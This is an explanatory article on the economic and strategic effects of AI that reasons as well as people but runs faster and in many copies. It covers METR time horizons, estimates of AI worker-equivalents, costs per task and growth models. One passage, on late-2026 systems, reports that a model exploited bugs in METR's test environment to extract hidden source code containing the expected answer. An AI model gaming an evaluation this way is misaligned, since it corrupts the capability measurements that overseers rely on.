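# The economic and strategic impact of AI that reasons as well as people but works faster, longer and in many copies

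## Human-level reasoning and the advantages added to it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that reasoned only as well as a capable person would still differ from that person in economically important ways. It could think faster, work through the night and run in as many copies as the available chips allowed. Economists, AI researchers and security scholars have tried to work out how such systems would affect wages, the pace of research and the power of states and companies. They disagree even about how to think of the systems. Some count them as additional workers and some as capital, like machines or buildings. Others think that the tasks AI cannot do will determine its effect, or that the main effect will be on who holds power. None of these views requires AI to have insight that a good professional lacks.

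Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of a word. A developer trains a model, at great expense, and then runs it to do work, which engineers call inference. Both stages use compute, or computing capacity, which engineers measure in operations or in chips of a standard type. A copy is one running instance of a model. An agent is a copy that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser and a place to write and test programs, and that carries out many steps by itself. In economics, a substitute replaces an input, as a dishwasher replaces a kitchen porter, while a complement makes an input more valuable, as a better oven does for a baker's work. The same AI system can be a substitute for the translator of a foreign contract and a complement to the lawyer who needs to read it.

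### What "human-level" means

People use "human-level AI" in two senses. *Human-Level AI* (AI Impacts, 2014) distinguishes a system that can do what a person does at any cost, even ten billion dollars a year, from one that can do it as cheaply as the person and in the same situations. The first sense matters for how governments and the public would react to such a system and what harm it could do. The second matters for jobs and growth, since an employer has little reason to replace a person with a machine that costs more.

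An experiment by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do, suggests how the two senses differ in practice. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR set six models to work on a public contest to train a language model in as little time as possible, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain in speed. METR put the cost of that work at about $2,500, a figure it called very uncertain. It then estimated the budget below which an agent was better value than a human and above which the human was, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The better agents could do the work, but people got more out of a large budget.

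The standard of comparison also varies between writers, and sometimes within one piece. The essay *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* defines its "artificial workers" as at least as good as a skilled person, but a few paragraphs later argues for systems at least as good as the average person. In much professional work, a skilled person does far better than an average one. According to AI Impacts, surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 used a still higher standard, that of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasts of when machines will meet that standard are not forecasts of when they will merely reason as well as people. Here, reasoning counts as human-level when it is about as good as a capable human professional's on the same problem, whatever its speed or cost.

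"On the same problem" is an important restriction, because a job is more than a series of problems. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on the AI industry, compares current models to a consultant whom a firm can hire only once. Each new consultant can read what the previous ones left behind, but does a finite amount of work and is then replaced. A replacement for an employee would have to join the team indefinitely and do the job from end to end. The excerpt puts great weight on the last fraction of a percent of the work. It gives a good example in customer-service systems, which still need some human intervention, so the firms that run them still need people.

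If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, then the first machine to qualify will be far better than people at many of them, as AI Impacts points out, because its skills will not all reach human level at the same time. A looser definition, which requires only that the machine be competitive with a person, better at some things and worse at others, is too broad. It could include a microscope, since a company may pay more for one than for a worker. The premise of human-level reasoning avoids part of this difficulty because it fixes only how well the system reasons and lets its other qualities vary.

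### The advantages

Speed is the simplest of these advantages. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, so a fault that would take a programmer a day to fix might take an agent a few hours. This is partly because agents write code faster, but largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up.

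Copying has no human counterpart at all. A hospital that needs a second radiologist must wait for someone to train for years or hire one away from another hospital. A firm with a model that reads scans as well as a radiologist needs only more chips, and the second copy is exactly as skilled as the first. (How many copies the world's chips would allow is a calculation of its own.)

Copies can also work around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job fills about 40 of them, so continuous running alone multiplies working time by a little over four. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* gives the example of a chief executive who finds that a competitor has launched a product at 2:00 in the morning and that customers' AI representatives are calling at 2:01 to hear the company's response. The example illustrates how round-the-clock work by one firm puts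 pressure on the hours of everyone who deals with it. The developer Anthropic said in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, and gave the example of building an office-messaging app. Rodriguez repeats the company's claim in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

The AI's breadth of knowledge comes from training on text from every field. Suppose a small manufacturer wants to change the solvent in a paint. The decision involves toxicology, customs rules, insurance and the chemistry of drying. The manufacturer would ordinarily pay several specialists or, more likely, go without advice on some of these subjects, but one copy of the AI can work on all four.

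Finally, one copy can pass what it learns to all the others. A school system that changes how it teaches a subject has to retrain its teachers one by one, over years. If the teachers were copies of one model, the change would take minutes. Current systems have less of this advantage than of the others. A model working as a consultant does not remember its last engagement, so its lessons reach other copies through written notes that they have to read, or through a new round of training by the developer.

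### Faster, more numerous, or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of mind that could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum wiki). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). It could do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, somewhat as people can do work that other animals cannot.

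Neither of the first two forms requires any single step of reasoning to be better than a human's. Speed and continuous running belong to the first form. Copying and shared learning belong to the second, since shared learning makes the group better without making its best member cleverer than a person. Breadth is harder to classify, because a conclusion that draws on both toxicology and insurance law may look like superior insight. But a team of human specialists with time to talk could reach it, so breadth also belongs to the collective form. These advantages don't always amount to superintelligence, though, because Bostrom's definition includes the word "vastly". A few hundred copies of a good accountant make a large accounting firm, which nobody calls a superintelligence.

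Speed and numbers bring different advantages. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one person would. A collective helps when the work splits into parts, but its members have to spend effort communicating. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable crowd at anything the crowd can do, with the possible exception of tasks that benefit from the variety of knowledge and approach that different people bring. Copies of one broad model would have much of that knowledge, but it is less clear whether they would vary as much in approach.

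Two of Bostrom's claims need care when used in arguments about economics. He notes that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, but component speed doesn't measure how fast a system finishes work, and the agents METR tested finished theirs only several times faster than people. He also holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. If that is right, enough fast human-level reasoning might in time lead to effects that need better-than-human reasoning, but only if it first succeeded in building a system capable of such reasoning.

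### How far the systems of late 2026 meet the premise

The best models now score higher than most people on many reasoning tests, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Rodriguez mentions that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. On other kinds of problems, the models' performance is uneven, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. The usual measure of task length is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced.

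METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. For every model METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time $t$. In simplified form:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long they take people, not by how long the model runs. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take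 people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

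The horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. Setting $p$ to 0.8 in the formula gives a task length of $h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which for $\beta=1$ is a quarter of the 50% figure. The Decoder reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Even an 80% success rate would be poor for an employee. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that it expects the trend there to look similar. That is a fair reply about the trend, but an employer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised also needs to know how long the 99% horizon is, which remains unknown.

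METR labels any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, and only five of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cheating has added to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, in one case to extract hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

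Equal jumps on METR's time-horizon scale can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's chart.

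METR's time horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. They are based on how long a task takes a newcomer to the project, and someone who knows the code may need far less time. The tasks are also cleaner than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR concedes, including that a program scores the work, no task involves dealing with other people, and few penalize mistakes. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

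Figures from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam calculates from them that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap depends on whose working time is measured, since an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even after dividing by ten, the extrapolations are three to four times too long.

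METR published a new round of tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress is still exponential on tasks where a computer can check success, but the models lag on tasks that someone has to judge. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

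## How many workers' worth of labour computers could supply

To estimate how much labour AI systems could supply, one has to convert chips into people. The usual unit is the worker-equivalent, the amount of AI work that would replace one full-time human on a stated set of tasks. The restriction to stated tasks matters, since no current system can replace a person at everything, and estimates based on today's models cover only what those models can already do. Most of the calculations have the same form. Suppose a company's chips can perform $C$ operations a day on inference, a model needs $f$ operations for each token, and a person's workday corresponds to $d$ tokens. The number of worker-equivalents is then

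$$N=\frac{C}{f\,d}$$

Outsiders can estimate $C$ and $f$ roughly from power bills, chip sales and prices. Estimating $d$ is much harder because human work isn't measured in tokens.

### From chips to tokens to workdays

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for the AI research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. About 44% of it, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to inference (running trained models). The paper estimates that chips running a language model do useful arithmetic at 5% to 30% of their peak rate, so these chips could perform about $10^{25}$ operations a day. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token. Each parameter takes two operations, so a token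 takes 100 to 600 billion operations, and the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If a message averages 4,000 tokens, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Business customers who connect their own software to the model might add a quarter, bringing the total to about 20 trillion. A mixture of the two estimates has a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

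Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in a human workday in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers, but only if one token from GPT-5 is worth as much as one token of human thought. The second uses METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A workday then corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens supply only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two, Epoch AI arrived at a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million workers and a median of 7 million, more than three times the 2.1 million people employed by the world's largest employer.

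The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom. Epoch AI kept both divisors because the ratio of machine to human tokens varies with the task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator would use in thinking, but several times more than a human on METR's programming tasks. The same chips could therefore do the work of many more translators than programmers, and a single figure for "workers" averages over an unspecified mix of tasks.

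### Why other methods give such different numbers

Before Epoch AI's estimate, some researchers had avoided tokens altogether and divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, OpenAI's $10^{25}$ a day is enough for about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but against 7 million it is about 70 times smaller. (A factor of 500 would fit the "tens of millions" of workers in the article's abstract, so it may come from an earlier version of the sum.)

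Part of the remaining gap arises because the 100,000 brains run day and night, while Epoch AI counts workers who do eight hours a day. Counted in eight-hour days, the brain-based method yields about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about 20. The rest comes from the method's assumption that a machine needs as many operations as a brain to do the same job. Eight hours of brain activity takes about $3\times10^{19}$ operations. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 needs between $8\times10^{16}$ and $5\times10^{18}$ for a workday's worth of METR's tasks, which is 6 to 360 times fewer. Much of the brain's activity goes to functions such as sight and balance, which don't help with tasks like debugging a program. Estimates of how many operations a brain performs are also very uncertain.

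*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, started from prices instead. In METR's study of time horizons, about $80 of model use did roughly 13 hours of human work, or $6 an hour. That was about half the cost of renting an H100 for an hour, so half an H100-hour should replace one hour of expert work. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of 8 million experts at any moment, or a little under 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. This figure is too low, partly because the price of model use includes the developer's profit, so each hour of work probably takes less chip time than the price implies. The chips can also run around the clock, so they could do the work of about 34 million people on 40-hour weeks.

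The estimates are easier to compare when converted to workers per chip, assuming each worker works eight hours a day. All the figures in this table are calculated from the sources' inputs.

| Conversion | What stands for a human workday | Worker-equivalents per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | about 165 |
| METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 5 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | both of the above | about 15 |
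| Price of model use | 4 H100-hours | 6 |
| The brain's computing power | $3\times10^{19}$ operations | 0.7 |

The price-based figure falls inside the range from METR's tasks, but this agreement gives only limited support to either estimate because both rest on METR's measurements of software work. It still suggests that the published totals differ widely mainly because some are based on real tasks, others on the speed of thought and others on neurons, and partly because they count different numbers of chips and hours.

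The estimate also depends on which tokens are counted. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps whenever it acts, so it reads far more than it writes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examined coding agents and found that about 90% of their tokens were text the model had already processed and stored, and only about 3% were output. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that METR gave to both agents and human experts, an agent read about 29 million tokens in an eight-hour run and wrote about half a million, according to METR figures that caseymilkweed quotes. If such a run counted as a workday, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal the labour of 38 million workers when divided by only the tokens written in a run, and about 640,000 when divided by all of them. The total and the divisor must count the same kind of token, but companies' published totals often don't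 separate the kinds.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. To write a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its processors, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. The chip can move the parameters once for a whole batch of copies, so adding copies raises total output with little extra time. But it also has to store the text each copy has read so far and move that to the processors, so each copy waits longer for its next token as the batch grows.

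Serving more users at once raises a computer's total output only up to a limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model. With fairly short requests, total output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users, and any further users only slow the others down. When each request carries 25,000 tokens of text, as is typical of coding agents, the limit is about 130 users.

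In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario of very fast AI progress *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) calculated how a fixed stock of chips could run either many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. He assumed a model with 10 trillion parameters and 1,000 chips of a kind he expected to exist in 2027, each with the computing power of 100 H100s. If every chip holds its own instance of the model, the remaining memory has room for 440 copies per chip, each writing 45 tokens a second. If ten chips share one instance and serve only ten copies, each copy writes 1,350 tokens a second. The first two rows below are Dean's figures, and the others are calculated from them, taking human thought as 8.3 tokens a second.

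| The same 1,000 chips | Many slow copies | A few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Speed compared with human thought | 5.4 times | 162 times |
| Worker-equivalents at 240,000 tokens a day | 7.1 million | 490,000 |
| Time for 440,000 separate tasks of 1 million tokens | 6 hours | 3.8 days |
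| Time for one unbroken chain of 10 million tokens | 2.6 days | 2 hours |

The 7.1 million worker-equivalents already include the copies' speed and longer hours. Each slow copy writes 5.4 times as fast as a person thinks and works three times as many hours a day, so it replaces about 16 people, and 440,000 times 16 is roughly 7.1 million. Multiplying by 16 again would count both advantages twice and give about 115 million. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million also includes both, because it divides everything the chips produce in 24 hours by what a person gets through in eight. It omits only weekend work, which would add a factor of 1.4.

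A fast mind may match a comparable crowd at nearly everything, as the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book concluded, but chips do not offer the two on even terms. Dean's fast copies are 30 times faster than his slow ones but 440 times fewer, so the chips produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. That may be a good bargain for a mathematician with a long proof in which each step depends on the one before. An insurer with half a million separate claims to assess would do far better with the slow copies. (Whether half a million copies achieve as much together as half a million people is a separate question.)

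Dean expected a leading AI company to settle in between, and to use about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. He forecast 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, rising to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Measured against human thinking speed, that is equivalent to about 25 million workers, rising to 93 million. Using the divisor from METR's tasks instead gives between less than a tenth and about a third of those numbers. Only the early 2027 figure fits the premise that AI reasons about as well as people. In Dean's scenario, the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion by late 2027 while becoming "vastly superintelligent", and AI does much of the research that makes this possible. A company whose AI researchers were only as good as people could not count on shrinking its model that much.

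### How much the chips of 2026 could supply

OpenAI has grown since Epoch AI made its estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and reports that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research that year. Half of 1.74 million is about 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 in the original estimate. If nothing else had changed, the median would rise from 7 million to about 12.7 million worker-equivalents, and the uncertainty in the chip count alone would give a range of 9 to 16 million. This calculation only rescales the original estimate, holding GPT-5's size and token use fixed and assuming that the even split still applied in December. It is still uncertain how many tokens make a workday, and that uncertainty is far larger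 than this correction.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. At 15 workers per chip, those would supply roughly 180 to 240 million worker-equivalents if every chip did nothing but run GPT-5. That is well below the world's billion knowledge workers, and the actual number is lower because many of the chips train models, rank social media posts or do other work. The five largest AI developers probably had less than half of the total, though who holds the chips matters more for questions of power than for this estimate.

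The stock is growing quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) finds that computing capacity for AI in the United States more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while spending on it grew by over 140% a year. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. In April 2025, Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later counted as sold. He expected 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

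Software improvements should make the number of worker-equivalents grow faster than the number of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates, conservatively by its own account, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI task threefold each year. Combined with a threefold annual increase in chips, that would multiply the possible workforce by nine every year. caseymilkweed similarly estimated that chips could match about 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027, if the cost of inference kept falling at least tenfold a year. These projections assume that developers use the savings to run more copies of the same model, but developers have often used them to run larger models that write longer answers.

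Some newer estimates count running agents instead of workers. Jason Li of Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If they never stopped, 33 million agents would put in about 100 million agent-workdays a day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, whatever it achieves. The amount an agent achieves in that time can vary enormously with the task. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that the world's computers could run 6.8 million agents in early 2026, and guesses that each could produce 10 to 100 times as much code or as many documents as a person. It expects the same agent to be no faster than a person, and often slower, at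 clicking through ordinary office software.

Companies' token use offers a rough check on the conversion from tokens to workers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Meta's 85,000 employees generated an average of about 1 million tokens each per day with AI, and that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million tokens from a leading model. Dividing Meta's total by the number of tokens per worker per day derived from METR's tasks would mean Meta already had the labour of 10,000 to 106,000 additional people. Perhaps it did get that much extra work done, but the token count isn't evidence of it, because an agent that makes no progress all day can use as many tokens as one that finishes the job.

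### What an hour of work costs

When AI can do a task, it usually costs much less than a person. Epoch AI gives the example of a bug that takes a software engineer an hour to fix. The engineer might earn $50 to $100 for that hour, while GPT-5 would use 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which cost $1 to $10. METR's figures, as caseymilkweed quotes them, are similar. More than 80% of the AI agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer paid $144 an hour would have. On RE-Bench, an eight-hour agent run cost about $123, compared with the $1,855 that METR paid its human experts.

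These comparisons leave out failures and the time people spend finding them. If an attempt costs $a$, checking it costs $v$ and it succeeds with probability $p$, then a usable result costs on average

$$\frac{a+v}{p}$$

assuming that the checks catch every failure and that a new attempt has the same chance as the last. Suppose an attempt at the engineer's bug costs $5, succeeds half the time, and takes a $75-an-hour colleague a quarter of an hour to check. A working fix then costs $47.50, not $5. If the tokens were free, it would still cost $37.50. The calculation is also kinder to AI than METR's results are, since there were many tasks on which GPT-5 failed every time, and there further attempts would only add to the bill.

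Researchers disagree about how fast the AI part of the cost is falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. According to Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated in September 2026 that it had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 on tests in mathematics, science and games.

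Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline with a different method. He combined 21,024 posted prices with thousands of test scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of constant quality. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, entirely because new models were better than old ones at similar prices. It did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, which is what an employer cares about. One version of the index rose and another fell, and every margin of error included zero. In the November 2026 version of the paper, he withdrew the per-task result he had reported earlier.

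This doesn't refute the 13-fold figure, and Zhu doesn't claim it does. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His task data also cover just 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance. And Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's index tracks prices across the whole market.

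Zhu's index and the 13-fold estimate could both be roughly right. In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, the cost of reaching a given total score fell sharply, but the typical price of a fully correct answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents between models from before 2026 and those released since July 2026. Even that fall came from cheaper models becoming able to answer correctly. For the same question, correct answers became more expensive, because their length grew faster than token prices fell. Reaching about 88% on the test's 150 answers costs under $3, and about 95% costs $8, while the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20. Gundlach and colleagues found the same split on a larger scale. The price of running the most advanced models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, while the price of any fixed level of performance fell.

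For AI that reasons as well as a person and no better, the relevant price is that of a fixed level of capability. Once a model can do a bookkeeper's work, a firm that needs only bookkeeping can wait for a cheaper model that does it equally well. Firms that want work at the limit of what AI can do will keep paying for the newest model and its long answers. If human-level reasoning on some kind of work first appears in the most expensive models, the first worker-equivalents will cost far more than later ones.

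A shortage of chips could also interrupt the fall in the price of AI work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens, by several rough measures, grows about tenfold. It also reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. While chips remain scarce, sellers of AI work can charge more than it costs to run the model, up to roughly what a person would charge for the same result.

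## The view that AI systems are additional workers

When businesses want to expand, their suppliers can make more machines, buildings and electricity. A firm can also hire workers away from other firms, but an economy as a whole cannot increase its number of adults by spending more, at least not within twenty years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, base much of their case for very fast growth on this difference. They argue that labour is the only input of its importance that people cannot increase by reinvesting what the economy produces. AI that could do a worker's job would change this, because people could buy more chips to run more copies of it. They therefore expect such AI to raise growth more than electricity, cars or computers did, none of which raised growth in rich countries above its usual rate of about 2% per person a year.

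### A machine that copies people

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* uses a thought experiment to isolate the effect of copying. It borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who steps into it. Each copy has the same skills and memories as the original and is no cleverer. Copies cost something to make, but there is no limit on their number. Some copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for helping to invent a gene-editing method, could run all the experiments she has no time for, while others took up physics or computer science.

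Karnofsky expects the duplicator to restart a feedback loop between population and output. For most of history, he argues, more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people, so growth accelerated. (He acknowledges a debate about whether the historical data show this.) The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly steady since. With the duplicator, higher output would again lead to more people, and an economy that now doubles every few decades might double every year or even every month until it ran short of energy or materials.

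In Karnofsky's numerical example, 100 people produce 100 units a year, a duplicate costs 10 units, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% in the first year. Without the ideas, population and output would still grow by 10% a year, but output per person would stay at one unit. The acceleration in growth therefore depends on new ideas, and therefore on how many more discoveries the extra researchers make.

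Unlike duplicated people, AI workers need chips and electricity but not houses or dinners. If they raise output by 10%, the same number of people share it, so output per person also rises by 10%. Copying AI workers can therefore make people richer even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in the objection that giving each person ten times as much is harder than supplying ten times as many people, because it may take better goods and not just more of them. But they reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology.

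### Labour that money can buy

The simplest model of this view has two inputs:

$$Y=A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.7},\qquad L=H+N$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is productivity and $K$ is capital, such as machines and buildings. Labour, $L$, is the number of human workers, $H$, plus the number of AI worker-equivalents, $N$. The exponents are from Erdil and Besiroglu. Economists still use versions of this model. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes it as the limiting case in which AI and people are perfect substitutes.

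Without AI workers, doubling the capital raises output by only 23%, since $2^{0.3}$ is about 1.23, and the next doubling costs twice as much for another 23%. Eventually all of a country's saving goes to replacing worn-out machines, and output per person grows only if productivity does. If savers can also buy AI workers, $N$, they can double capital and labour together, which doubles output and pays for the next doubling. The number of human workers then no longer limits output per person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise attributes the takeoff in growth to the fact that computing power per person, unlike the number of brains per person, can increase.

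AI need not keep getting cheaper for firms to start using it as additional workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) analyses a similar model in which a robot always costs the same. At first firms buy only equipment for their human workers. As equipment accumulates, each extra worker becomes more valuable, until a robot is worth its price. So if machines that can do all work can be built, however high their price, continued growth will eventually make them worth buying.

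The effect would appear slowly at first. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI was 7 million worker-equivalents, compared with a world workforce of about 3.5 billion. The table below assumes that these 7 million could do every kind of work, that their number doubles every year, and that productivity and the human workforce stay the same. It compares the resulting output with what people would produce alone.

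| Year | AI worker-equivalents | Output if capital stays fixed | Output if capital grows in step with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 224 million | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 7 | 896 million | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 1.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 9 | 3.6 billion | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 7.2 billion | 2.18 | 3.05 |

It takes about nine doublings for the AI workers to match the human workforce. If capital is fixed, twice as many workers then share the same machines and buildings, and output is a little over 60% higher. Output doubles if capital grows in step with the workforce. After five years the gain is still only 4% to 6%, which would be hard to detect in ordinary growth statistics, but in the ninth year alone output grows by 34% if capital keeps up. Weak effects today are therefore consistent with this view, but they don't support it, because they are equally consistent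 with AI that never matters much.

The 7 million is only one company's supply. All the world's running chips could have supplied 180 to 240 million, which would have to double about four times to match the human workforce. Trammell and Korinek make a more cautious estimate, based on the computing power of a brain, that the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. But they report that this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, 10 million would become 3.5 billion in about seven years.

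The argument depends on only one of AI's advantages over people, which is that it can be copied, and on each copy earning more than it costs. Speed and round-the-clock work help by lowering that cost, and the count of worker-equivalents already includes both. Breadth is useful but not essential, since a developer could train one model for bookkeeping and another for translation. Shared learning mainly saves on training. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that an employer can copy the best system instead of hiring from a mixed pool of applicants. The argument also does not require AI to reason better than people, since they assume an AI worker is only as productive as the average American worker.

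### How fast such an economy would grow

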